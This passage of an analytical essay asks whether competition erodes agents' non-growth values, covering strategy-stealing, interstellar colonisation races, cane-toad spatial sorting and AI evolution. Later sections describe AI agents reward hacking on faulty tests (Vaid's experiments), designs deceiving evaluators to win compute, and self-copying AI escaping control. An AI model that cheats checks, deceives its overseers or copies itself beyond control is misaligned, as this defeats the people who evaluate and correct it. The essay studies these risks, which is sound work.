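The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. The humans' own AI systems would search for good plans the same way the hostile AI does, so the humans don't have to watch the hostile AI and imitate its moves.

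### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several are about persuasion, bargaining or the difficulty of building AI that does what its owners want. Four others affect growth more directly.

People want to spend some of their resources now. If humans invest a tenth of their 99 percent of resources and the AI invests all of its 1 percent, the AI makes about 9 percent of the total investment and can expect roughly a tenth of the future instead of a hundredth. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't otherwise change the competition. He is right if people leave the invested tenth to grow untouched. If they instead spend nine tenths of their income every year, they grow only a tenth as fast as the AI, and it overtakes them after its holdings have doubled a little more than seven times.

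Humans are also fragile, so keeping them safe is a form of upkeep that they can't postpone. They need food, clean air and protection from disease, and they may have to stay alive and sane to decide what their AI systems should eventually do with the resources. A rival whose goals are stored in software could threaten them with a plague that wouldn't harm it.

Keeping values from drifting during the wait also takes effort. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care what their successors value can put that effort into growth instead.

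The remaining problem is recklessness. Suppose that a gamble would raise a group's share of the future by a tenth but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. An AI that expects 1 percent of the future would raise its expected share to almost 1.09 percent by taking the gamble. Humans who expect 99 percent could gain at most one more percentage point, and the risk of extinction would offset that gain. Each of the 99 human groups could take the same gamble as the AI, but it would be risking the futures of 98 others that it cares about. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden argues more generally that smaller groups have less reason to help prevent extinction, although they benefit as much when others prevent it.

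A game shows how a reckless player can win with the same moves as its opponent. Players A and B compete for a prize that only one can have. Winning is worth 3 to either player. If B wins, A gets 2, because A would rather B have the prize than see it destroyed. If A wins, B gets nothing. Each player in turn, starting with A, can surrender, pass or press a button. The button gives whoever presses it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying the prize. If both pass, a fair coin decides the winner.

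B would press the button if it got a turn, since pressing is worth 1.8 on average and the coin only 1.5. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. B wins without pressing the button because A cares about what happens after it loses.

Taylor's argument requires that one side's gain always equal the other's loss, which isn't true in this game. Defenders of the assumption reply that this condition nearly holds among agents who care mainly about the distant future and have solved the problem of controlling their AI, because they compete for roughly fixed resources.

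Christiano thinks recklessness matters little, since killing everyone on purpose is much easier than doing it by accident. The researcher Wei Dai replied that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end all suffering, and could build an AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

### Patience, obedience and hidden plans

Dai called Christiano's treatment of present spending "too glib" because people might conclude after long reflection that they should have cared far more about the distant future. If so, even a one-time advantage for the AI could lose them much of what they would most have wanted. Dai also noted that some people's preferences are inconsistent over time. Someone who always plans to start saving next year may never do so, and such a person can't carry out even a good plan to postpone spending.

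Christiano shares some of this worry. He is especially worried that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than spending the money on holidays, because the AI would go on using the resources to compete for somebody else's ends.

Dai and Christiano disagreed more sharply about obedience. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, so a rival that simply pursues its own long-term goal should plan better. Christiano replied that the user's instructions need not be as specific as starting a car company. The user could tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of that money, or to gain influence that the user can direct later. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment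 without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that does only what its user can follow is easier to trust, but it may not be able to compete with one that plans decades ahead. Christiano answered that he had meant the methods in those writings as steps in training. The finished system would learn from a still more capable AI, which would know as much as any rival about which resources are useful.

Dai also worried about strategies too subtle for humans to notice or understand. Christiano thought the humans' AI could find equally good strategies without understanding the rival's, as long as it searched just as well. Even if it knew nothing about its user's wishes, it could look for plans that would help with almost any long-term goal. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about subtle strategies, but not to the worry about ones the user would refuse to adopt. Dai's example is a rival that gains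 resources by running huge numbers of suffering minds, perhaps partly because nobody decent would copy it. Christiano wasn't sure a rival could deliberately make its strategy impossible to copy.

### Hanson's race between the stars

Postponement would have to last longest in space, where an agent could expand for billions of years before running out of territory. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how competition might affect settlers over such a period. In his model, settlers send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, and each seed that survives grows into a colony that launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary, that the first seed to land at an oasis owns it, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest settlers to take over the leading edge of the expansion.

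The number of new colonies that a colony at the leading edge can expect to found is

R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after the fixed expense of building a launcher, C is what each seed uses up, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. At a stable leading edge this number is exactly one. If colonies there could regularly found two, some of them would accept fewer successors in exchange for more speed, by launching sooner or aiming farther, and would leave the others behind.

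Colonies at the leading edge therefore have no spare resources for other ends. If a colony and its descendants each diverted 1 percent of their resources, each would found an average of 0.99 successors, and their line would halve about every 69 generations. But tougher seeds would greatly reduce the number a colony must launch. If the risk per light-year is constant and a trillion ordinary seeds are needed for one to arrive, a million seeds that are twice as tough would be enough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. The colony could use up to a million times as many resources on each twice-as-tough seed without needing more in total.

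The settlers also postpone, since a colony does best by growing until its local growth slows and then launching nearly all its seeds at once. But they never stop to enjoy what they have built. Those who fall behind still have their ancestors' wish to be in front, so they chase the leading edge instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

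Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, was less bleak about the regions behind the frontier. A lineage could leave a few settlers at each oasis and stay competitive for a long time, because selection against diverting a tiny fraction of resources is weak. Those settlers could then develop the oasis and fill empty ones nearby. Long after the frontier had passed, their descendants would hold most inhabited places, and the race to colonize might have little influence on how they lived. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his whole scenario would describe at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants a million years from now.

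### What a moving frontier selects

Biologists have observed a frontier changing the cane toads that settle it in Australia. According to NESCent's *Rapid Evolution in Cane Toads*, the toads spread by about 10 kilometres a year at first and later by about 50. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that longer-legged toads tended to arrive first, based on toads caught over ten months as the invasion passed their study site. The University of Waikato blog gives the correlation between leg length and order of arrival as −0.34 among 552 toads, so leg length accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in order of arrival.

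Later work complicated the story about legs. *It is lonely at the front* (2016) found that toads' legs became shorter relative to their bodies over much of the invasion, and longer again only near the front. Long legs help a toad leap away from predators but may suit it poorly for months of steady travel. *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, by Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, found that toads from the front had more endurance than toads from long-settled areas but were no faster. Toads from the front also moved more often, went farther each time and followed straighter paths.

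*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (2021) compared toads at the invasion front with toads in their native range, which move little. So the toads at the front had begun to travel more, rather than those behind them having slowed down. Captive-raised offspring showed that the tendency to travel is partly inherited.

A frontier can produce this result even if fast toads don't survive or breed better than slow ones. In 2011 Richard Shine and colleagues described a process called spatial sorting. As *Tumor Evolution in Space* explains, the fastest animals collect at the front, so they mostly mate with each other. If speed is inherited, some of their offspring will be even faster, according to *Can spatial sorting associated with spawning migration explain evolution of body size*.

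*Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* reports an experiment that isolated this effect. In some populations the researchers let the fastest individuals gather at the front, and in others they shuffled the individuals to prevent it. After ten generations, the sorted populations had spread 8.9 percent farther on average than the shuffled ones. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much, and the two slowest populations were both sorted. Over a few generations, chance can therefore matter more than sorting to how fast a frontier moves.

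This supports Hanson's claim that a frontier selects for speed. However, sorting acts only on how fast a lineage moves, not on what it plans to do on arrival. A toad that stopped to sing would fall behind, but a probe could carry instructions to build a concert hall in ten billion years without travelling noticeably slower.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts are pure replicators that want only to expand as quickly as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then turn to their other ends.

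A probe that can copy itself needs engines, fuel, a factory and an AI with a lot of technical knowledge. Instructions to start pursuing welfare one day might add a billionth to its data, and the data would be a small part of its mass. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would then arrive less than four days after the Locusts.

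If the first probe to reach a galaxy took all of it, a difference of four days could decide who owned it. Chance would also affect arrival times, because probes hit dust, break down and stop at stars that are unevenly spaced. If chance made the gap between arrivals vary with a standard deviation of only one year, the slower probe would still arrive first 49.6 percent of the time.

In an endless universe, however, even a lag of a trillionth would eventually be too much. If the civilisations began 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians would be that far behind after travelling 10 trillion light-years, and a trillion light-years behind after travelling a trillion trillion. By then, the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken nearly everything beyond.

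In the real universe, the race would end long before then, because expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) puts the farthest reachable point at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Over that distance, a trillionth amounts to less than six days of travel.

The limit also means that the postponement would eventually end. While many galaxies remained unclaimed, the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed whenever this gained them more than it used up. As the universe filled, burning would gain them less, and in the last galaxies it would gain them nothing. Hanson replied that this could work for settlers patient enough to compete fiercely until then, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that giving a probe self-control is a different problem from finding a human that patient.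 His argument also requires the instructions to survive billions of years of copying.

### How many generations the race lasts

Selection needs a great many generations to shape Hanson's settlers. Ships that hop 10 light-years at a time would take a billion generations to cross 10 billion light-years. In the 2008 chapter, he assumes that no seed can reliably travel even a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider much longer voyages in *Eternity in six hours*. *Relativistic Colonization* summarises their scheme as one in which a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy, where each probe copies itself and sends the copies to every star.

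With only two rounds of launching, selection would barely favor pure replicators. A lineage that diverted 1 percent of its resources to other ends in each round would end up with about 2 percent fewer successors than one that diverted nothing. If it did the same for a billion generations, it would disappear. Whether probes can survive voyages between galaxies may therefore matter more than how much their senders want to devote to ends such as art.

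Direct voyages create a different danger for agents that spend early. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans. The richer group sends probes to all the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make its probes slightly faster, so it arrives first everywhere and the other group gets nothing. A mixed agent that spent a few percent of its resources before the launch could therefore lose everything to a rival that started with the same amount and saved it.

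Dust and radiation weaken this result because they limit how fast a probe can safely go. Once both groups reach that limit, extra resources only let a group send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, since having more of them improves the richer group's odds but still leaves the poorer group some chance.

A group can also overcome a poor start by growing first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years if it launched at once. If it settles nearby systems first and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

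### What burning resources can buy

Shulman's argument also depends on how much of the universe would be left by the time the Eudaimonians started to enjoy it. Sandberg works out how fast a civilisation's probes can go if it builds a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them:

speed = √(1 − f²) × speed of light

The table applies this to a journey of a billion light-years, leaving out dust and the fuel needed to slow down.

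| Mass built into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrives behind a ray of light by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 10% | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 1% | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Burning more mass gets a probe to its destination sooner, so rivals might keep burning more. A group that burned 99.9 percent of its mass would beat one that burned 99 percent by almost 50,000 years. But dust and radiation would eventually stop the probes from going any faster, and the fuel is tiny compared with what they can reach. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system could launch thousands of tonnes of probes at about 96 percent of light speed towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste much of the universe.

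Competition could still waste resources in two ways. Rivals at the speed limit might keep gambling resources on small chances of getting ahead, which could use up any amount. Settlers far apart also can't enforce agreements, so bad rules at the start could lead to great waste later. Sandberg thinks most of the universe's resources would be far more valuable in the distant future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

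People who debate the strategy-stealing assumption disagree about how serious this is. Some think a small fraction of the available resources would be enough to send enormous numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed, so there is little reason to use more. Others reply that rivals could always send more colony ships or armed escorts, even if none could go faster. Sandberg's calculations support the first group on fuel, but they can't show how large an escort a probe would need, because that depends on weapons nobody has built.

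### Wasteful races and rivals who want growth itself

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of harmful competition that writers often confuse. One is a wasteful race that every participant would gladly end through a binding agreement, which better technology might help them make. The other is a race against a rival that wants growth itself and so has no reason to agree to stop.

In a simple model, two agents each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to the resources each burns from the first. If both want to keep as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, gets half of the second, and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy equally without racing, each would have finished with a whole one.

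Now suppose that one of them is a pure replicator that burns its entire half to reach the second galaxy.

| What happens | Mixed agent ends with | Other agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Two mixed agents agree not to race | 1.00 galaxy | 1.00 galaxy |
| Two mixed agents race | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mixed agent faces a pure replicator and keeps as much as it can | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Mixed agent burns everything too | 0.50 | 0.50 |

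The mixed agent does best for itself against the pure replicator by burning about a fifth of a galaxy. It finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy but is now smaller than the replicator, which will be a handicap if there is a third galaxy to race for. If it instead burns its entire half, as the replicator does, the two stay equal in size but it has less to enjoy. A patient agent could match the pure replicator through a long series of galaxies and still end up with only half of the last one, because the two would have burned all the others.

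A mixed agent can therefore keep its share and still fail to achieve the ends it postponed, because the resources it meant to spend on them have been burned. How much it loses depends on whether burning brings more territory, as the model assumes, or soon stops helping, as Sandberg's speed limits suggest.

An agent that only wants paperclips would be much easier to bargain with than a pure replicator, because it would gain as much as the Eudaimonians from a treaty against burning galaxies. Carlsmith therefore expects bargaining to prevent many wasteful races but not to stop pure replicators. Stopping them would require enforced limits on who may grow.

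### Whether defenders have the advantage in space

Even without any burning, an agent that stops growing must defend what it has. Suppose that a successful attacker must spend *k* times as much as the defender spends on defence, and that it captures everything the defender did not spend on defence. An attack is then unprofitable as long as the defender spends at least 1/(1 + *k*) of its resources on defence. If *k* is 10, a mixed agent can spend 91 percent of its resources on other ends. If *k* is 1, it can spend half, and if *k* is 0.1, it can spend 9 percent.

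Hanson expects defenders to repel invaders easily, because an invader has to carry everything it needs across interstellar space, while the defender has a whole oasis to draw on. Even a moderately developed colony could make an invasion use up more resources than it gained. But weapons that destroy an oasis from far away might be within a rival's means, and they would be useful to a rival that wanted the owner gone and didn't need the oasis.

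Sandberg assumes that nobody can take settled territory. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to burn its resources before an invader reached them, leaving the invader worse off than if it had stayed home. This threat would be less convincing from a mixed agent that had already filled its territory with people and art, because it would have to destroy what it had waited to enjoy. The threat also fails against an invader that wants something other than resources, as Sandberg acknowledges.

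Shulman thought that an agent could protect itself partly by using its resources quickly. Settlers might lose a star if they planned to draw energy from it over trillions of years, but they could use much of its energy to support happy lives before anyone arrived to take it. This would rule out the very long-term plans that Sandberg considers most valuable.

Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people say that space warfare favours the defender. If it doesn't, a mixed agent would have to match the weapons of pure replicators, who would be willing to keep building them. One reader of the talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage, and estimated that leaving pure replicators entirely alone would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. That estimate is a judgement, since nobody has experience of interstellar war.

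In an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on evolutionary biology and theories of how states behave without a government above them to argue that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Critics object that civilisations are highly unlikely to fight across interstellar distances in the way Torres describes. But an agent that postpones its other ends could lose what it has saved to a weapon that captures no territory. Some physicists have suggested that empty space might not be in its most stable state and that a disturbance could set off a collapse spreading at nearly the speed of light. If anyone could trigger such a collapse deliberately, a small group could destroy everything that others had saved, however well they defended it.

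## Are AI systems under this kind of selection?

AI systems already multiply by copying, and some designs spread while others disappear. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, their offspring must resemble them, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three. Philosophers who reject his conclusion agree that the conditions are met, but disagree with him about what kind of AI will result.

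### Variation, inheritance and copying

AI systems vary because developers offer many models and users adapt them with their own instructions and tools. Hendrycks expects this variety to last because armies, companies and households want different things from AI, and because several different systems working together make fewer mistakes than one.

AI systems can inherit traits in more ways than animals do. A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without errors. A new model may start with fresh weights but still inherit data, training methods and design from the old one. Rivals also imitate each other. Microsoft, for example, gave up Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. A design can therefore spread even if its inventor gains no customers.

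Who decides how far a trait spreads depends on how it passes on.

| What varies | How it passes on | Who decides how far it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact copying, or further training | Developers and customers; anyone, once the weights are public |
| Training data and methods | Reuse in the next model, sometimes by a rival | Developers |
| An agent's instructions and tools | Copying and editing | Users, sometimes through automatic tests |
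| Notes and records that agents share | Other agents read them | Whoever runs the system |

Meeting the three conditions makes selection possible, but selection removes an AI system's other ends only if pursuing them leads people to run fewer copies. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation by George Price that separates selection from other causes of change:

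change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative copying success + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose two models run in equal numbers. One spends 10 percent of its effort checking whether its work could harm outsiders, and the other spends none, so the average is 5 percent. Over a year, the careful model's copies double and the other's triple. The average falls to 4 percent, entirely through selection. If the developer then retrains the careful model to spend only 5 percent, the average falls to 2 percent, but this second drop isn't due to selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the same distinction. In its Darwinian case, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares change.

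### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread itself at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother will then mate with him sooner. An AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense too.

1. Many different AI agents will exist, and later ones will resemble earlier ones.
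2. Competing firms and governments will hand more decisions to AI and check it less.
3. They will adopt the most effective agents they can find.
4. Selfish agents will tend to be the most effective, because weaker constraints leave them more ways to succeed.
5. The conditions that lead animals to help others will not lead advanced AI systems to help humans.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will be selfish. Animals mostly help relatives or partners who can return the favour, and humans may be neither to far more capable machines.

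He expects people to give up control gradually. A firm that has used AI for a year to write advertisements from detailed instructions may find it easier to ask for a new campaign. Later it may give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to give up control lose to competitors that do.

To show why weaker constraints help, Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can, and occasionally more. People are also more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to replace than one a company's daily work depends on, so systems that are hard to remove will accumulate.

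But extra options help an agent only if nobody avoids it for having them. A firm may well prefer to trust its bank account to an agent that never breaks the law. The historical evidence for the argument is also limited. Hendrycks points to the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which followed rules that engineers could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands. Competition did lead engineers to give up transparency they valued in return for performance, but that doesn't show that AI systems became more selfish.

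A selfish agent in this sense also does not have to be a pure replicator. It could trick customers into running more copies of it, then have those copies spend a tenth of their time on music.

### Bred like dogs

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) points out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet most breeds are gentle with people, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and run.

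AI evolution differs from biological evolution in other ways too. Ideas pass freely between firms, which makes lineages less distinct, and engineers make large, planned changes rather than relying on small, accidental ones. Boudry and Friederich think these differences weaken natural selection. They do weaken selection between separate lineages, but a profitable trait might spread even faster when every firm can copy it.

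Domestication makes the result depend on what the breeders want, so it doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI for killing while keeping full control of its reproduction.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where values come from. Living things must constantly feed and repair themselves, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and to compete for resources. An AI system does nothing to restore its own power if the electricity fails, because the data centre's staff do that. People keep the systems that satisfy them, and training rewards answers that people like. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive and flattering. This has its own dangers, since chatbots have already encouraged delusions and suicide in some users.

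Hendrycks, too, lists flattery among the traits that could spread, since it makes a system appear more useful than it is. He and Heylighen disagree about the desire for power. Heylighen finds nothing in the selection or training of AI that would produce it. That seems too strong, because a customer who pays an agent to win contracts or make money is rewarding it for acquiring resources. His account fits question-answering chatbots better than agents that pursue a goal for days.

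Domestication also threatens an AI system's other ends. Buyers who choose AI for its usefulness will keep honesty if they want it, but they have no reason to pay for ends that don't serve them. An AI system that spent a tenth of its computing time writing poetry for its own pleasure would do a tenth less work for the same money. Selection by buyers would then produce obedient workers instead of selfish replicators, but it would still eliminate ends like writing poetry for pleasure.

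### Breeders who have to compete

The comparison with dogs assumes that breeders are free to choose what they like. A family loses nothing by picking a gentle puppy. But Hendrycks argues that firms and governments will adopt "the most effective possible AI agents" to beat their rivals. If the pressure is strong enough, buyers must select the most competitive agents, and those who prefer gentler ones lose their influence over what gets copied.

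Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines became much safer despite fierce competition, because passengers and regulators punished the unsafe ones. For example, security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand its workings less well. But they add that traditional breeders, despite producing some poisonous potatoes, mostly got what they wanted without understanding genes.

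*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter essay on the same argument, argues that even hostile states don't want AI that could turn against them, though national rivalry might seem harsher than a consumer market. This is a good reason to expect buyers to select for obedience, but a much weaker reason to expect them to protect anyone else. For example, a firm under pressure may want an agent that is honest with its managers but deceives its customers.

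Buyers may also fail to notice what they are selecting. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each design gets. If this amount depends on ability plus skill at deceiving the evaluators, a design that scores 8 for ability and 4 for deception beats an honest one that scores 10 for ability. Over time, selection favours designs that are as good as possible at both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Selection would also work against deception if evaluators caught it often enough and cut off computing power to the designs responsible.

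Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone directing it. They fear that AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that this is breeding because humans still choose the tests.

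Public weights are a harder case because anyone can copy and modify them, and hobbyists, criminals and advertisers all select for different things. Boudry compares this to medieval dog breeding, which thousands of people did without a central plan. Their different tastes made the breeds diverge, so he thinks having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on selfishness.

Müller and colleagues argue in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeding can go wrong, because tests reveal only how a system behaves during the tests. For example, a model that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a disaster. Müller and colleagues also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without being told to, but say that evolution did not cause this.

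If such copies escaped and survived, their success would depend only on how well they kept copying themselves. Selection would then favour something close to a pure replicator. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to wipe out escaped AI to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry agrees that this danger is real and thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

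### What exact copying can preserve

Digital copying is more reliable than biological copying. According to figures that Boudry and Friederich quote, animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA in each generation. A computer can calculate a short code from the original and another from the copy, then discard the copy if the codes differ. With a standard 256-bit code, a damaged copy would pass by chance about once in 10^77 attempts. Values stored in the weights can't drift when people copy them this way. If every copy in the world came from a single model, the weights would have no variation for selection to act on.

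But where several AI models compete, exact copying also helps the fastest one win. In Harris's mathematical model, success may not increase if designs can't copy themselves exactly, because a successful design may have poor successors. He proves that success approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every design has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies.

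Developers keep replacing their models, and each round of retraining can change the models' values, by accident or because the developer wants different ones. If each round had a 2 percent chance of removing a particular end, half of all lineages would lose it within about 34 rounds, even without selection.

Outsourcing can change an agent's behaviour without changing the agent. If an AI system hires others to negotiate for it, the negotiation will in effect be limited by their scruples, and a supplier can replace those negotiators at any time.

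Learning makes identical copies diverge. Heylighen notes that in current chatbots, the text of earlier conversations affects later answers even when the weights stay fixed. A developer could keep erasing these memories and restoring the original weights, but would then lose whatever the system had learned.

### Will values and competition separate?

Competition would stop shaping values if agents could make sure all their successors shared their values. The mix of values at that point could then last forever, because agents could postpone pursuing any end that slowed them down.

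However, as Carlsmith noted, agents that don't care what their successors value don't need to spend effort keeping them loyal. They can also experiment more freely with new designs, distant copies and unfamiliar experiences. People face the same problem. Some believers avoid new ideas that might weaken their faith, and some countries took the risk of founding colonies that later broke away. But several of those colonies became very influential, and the countries that founded them gained influence through them.

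But an agent that never checks its successors will soon have few that resemble it, so competition should favour a moderate amount of checking. Suppose that, without checks, drift reduces the growth of the holdings that serve an agent's original values by 5 percent, and that each 1 percent of growth the agent gives up to run checks halves this loss. The total loss is then 3.5 percent if it gives up 1 percent, 3.25 percent if it gives up 2, and about 3.6 percent if it gives up 3. Giving up around 2 percent is best, but some drift remains. Relative to the holdings of a rival that doesn't mind drifting, the holdings that still serve the agent's original values halve about once every 31 times the rival's holdings double.

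One proposed solution is to keep an AI system's goals in a separate component that upgrades don't change. Current systems have no such component, since their goals are mixed up with everything else they have learned. Even if they had one, a redesigned system might interpret the same goals differently. A single government or AI system could also become powerful enough to end competition, but its departments or subsystems might still compete with each other, and those that gained influence could change the goals of the whole.

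If values do remain subject to competition, an AI that postponed human ends while it grew might lose them over an enormous number of redesigns. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have the same difficulty, so a future full of paperclips is also less likely in this case. Competition also need not produce the same result everywhere. Animals still have traits that their ancestors acquired by accident hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since.

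The argument is convincing only if redesigned successors are hard to check. It is very easy to confirm that a copy is exact, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a new, more capable mind has kept the old one's values. An agent could avoid the problem by never redesigning itself, but it would fall behind rivals that kept improving. Competition is therefore likely to keep shaping values as long as redesign brings large gains.

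### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change each other's behaviour without any retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of an AI model. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could report the fault or pass the test by breaking a rule in their instructions. In most experiments, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

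| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing yet in the record | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |

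The 33 percent came mostly from one sentence, which told teams that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid removed it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Models also differed. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

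Vaid tested how far cheating would spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each and letting every agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

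For the models, this is imitation, not selection. Vaid fixed the number of agents in advance, their weights never changed, and nobody ran extra copies of the ones that cheated. The selection term in Price's equation is therefore zero, and all the change comes from agents altering their behaviour.

If one counts methods of solving the problem instead of agents, the result does show a simple form of selection. Some methods gained more imitators than others, and a cheat marked as accepted gained more than the same cheat marked as rejected. But inheritance was weak. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only their predecessors' notes, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent without the bad example. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

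Models could come under selection if customers chose them by how many tests they passed. Suppose one real task in a hundred has a fault of this kind. A model that always cheats on those tasks then passes about 1 percent more tasks than an equally able honest one. If copies multiplied in proportion to tasks passed, the honest model's numbers would halve relative to the other's in roughly 70 rounds of copying. A small difference in ability would easily outweigh that effect, as would customers punishing cheating. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or the training data of later models.

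The experiments used one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Evidence from real incidents supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seemed to spread from agent to agent, but cautions that the agents who joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

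### What would count as evidence

To show that AI systems are losing a value because models that have it are copied less, researchers would first have to measure that value in several lineages of models and confirm that successors inherit it. They would then have to show that the value itself causes people to run fewer copies of those models. A firm could test this by offering customers two versions of one model that differed only in how readily they reported faults. Finally, the researchers would have to track the number of copies over several generations and subtract the effects of retraining and imitation.

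As of late 2026, nobody appears to have done this for any value. Boudry says that a truly Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he sees the opposite happening, because developers retrain models that deceive. He cites Will Rinehart's claim that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend. But retraining isn't selection between lineages either, so these improvements can't show what selection would do without retraining.

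In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess whether a deployed system has acquired replication, heredity, variation and selection. Such assessments could supply some of the missing measurements, but would also need to record how many copies of each model people run, which developers seldom publish.

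## Does competition wear down the commitments of AI firms?

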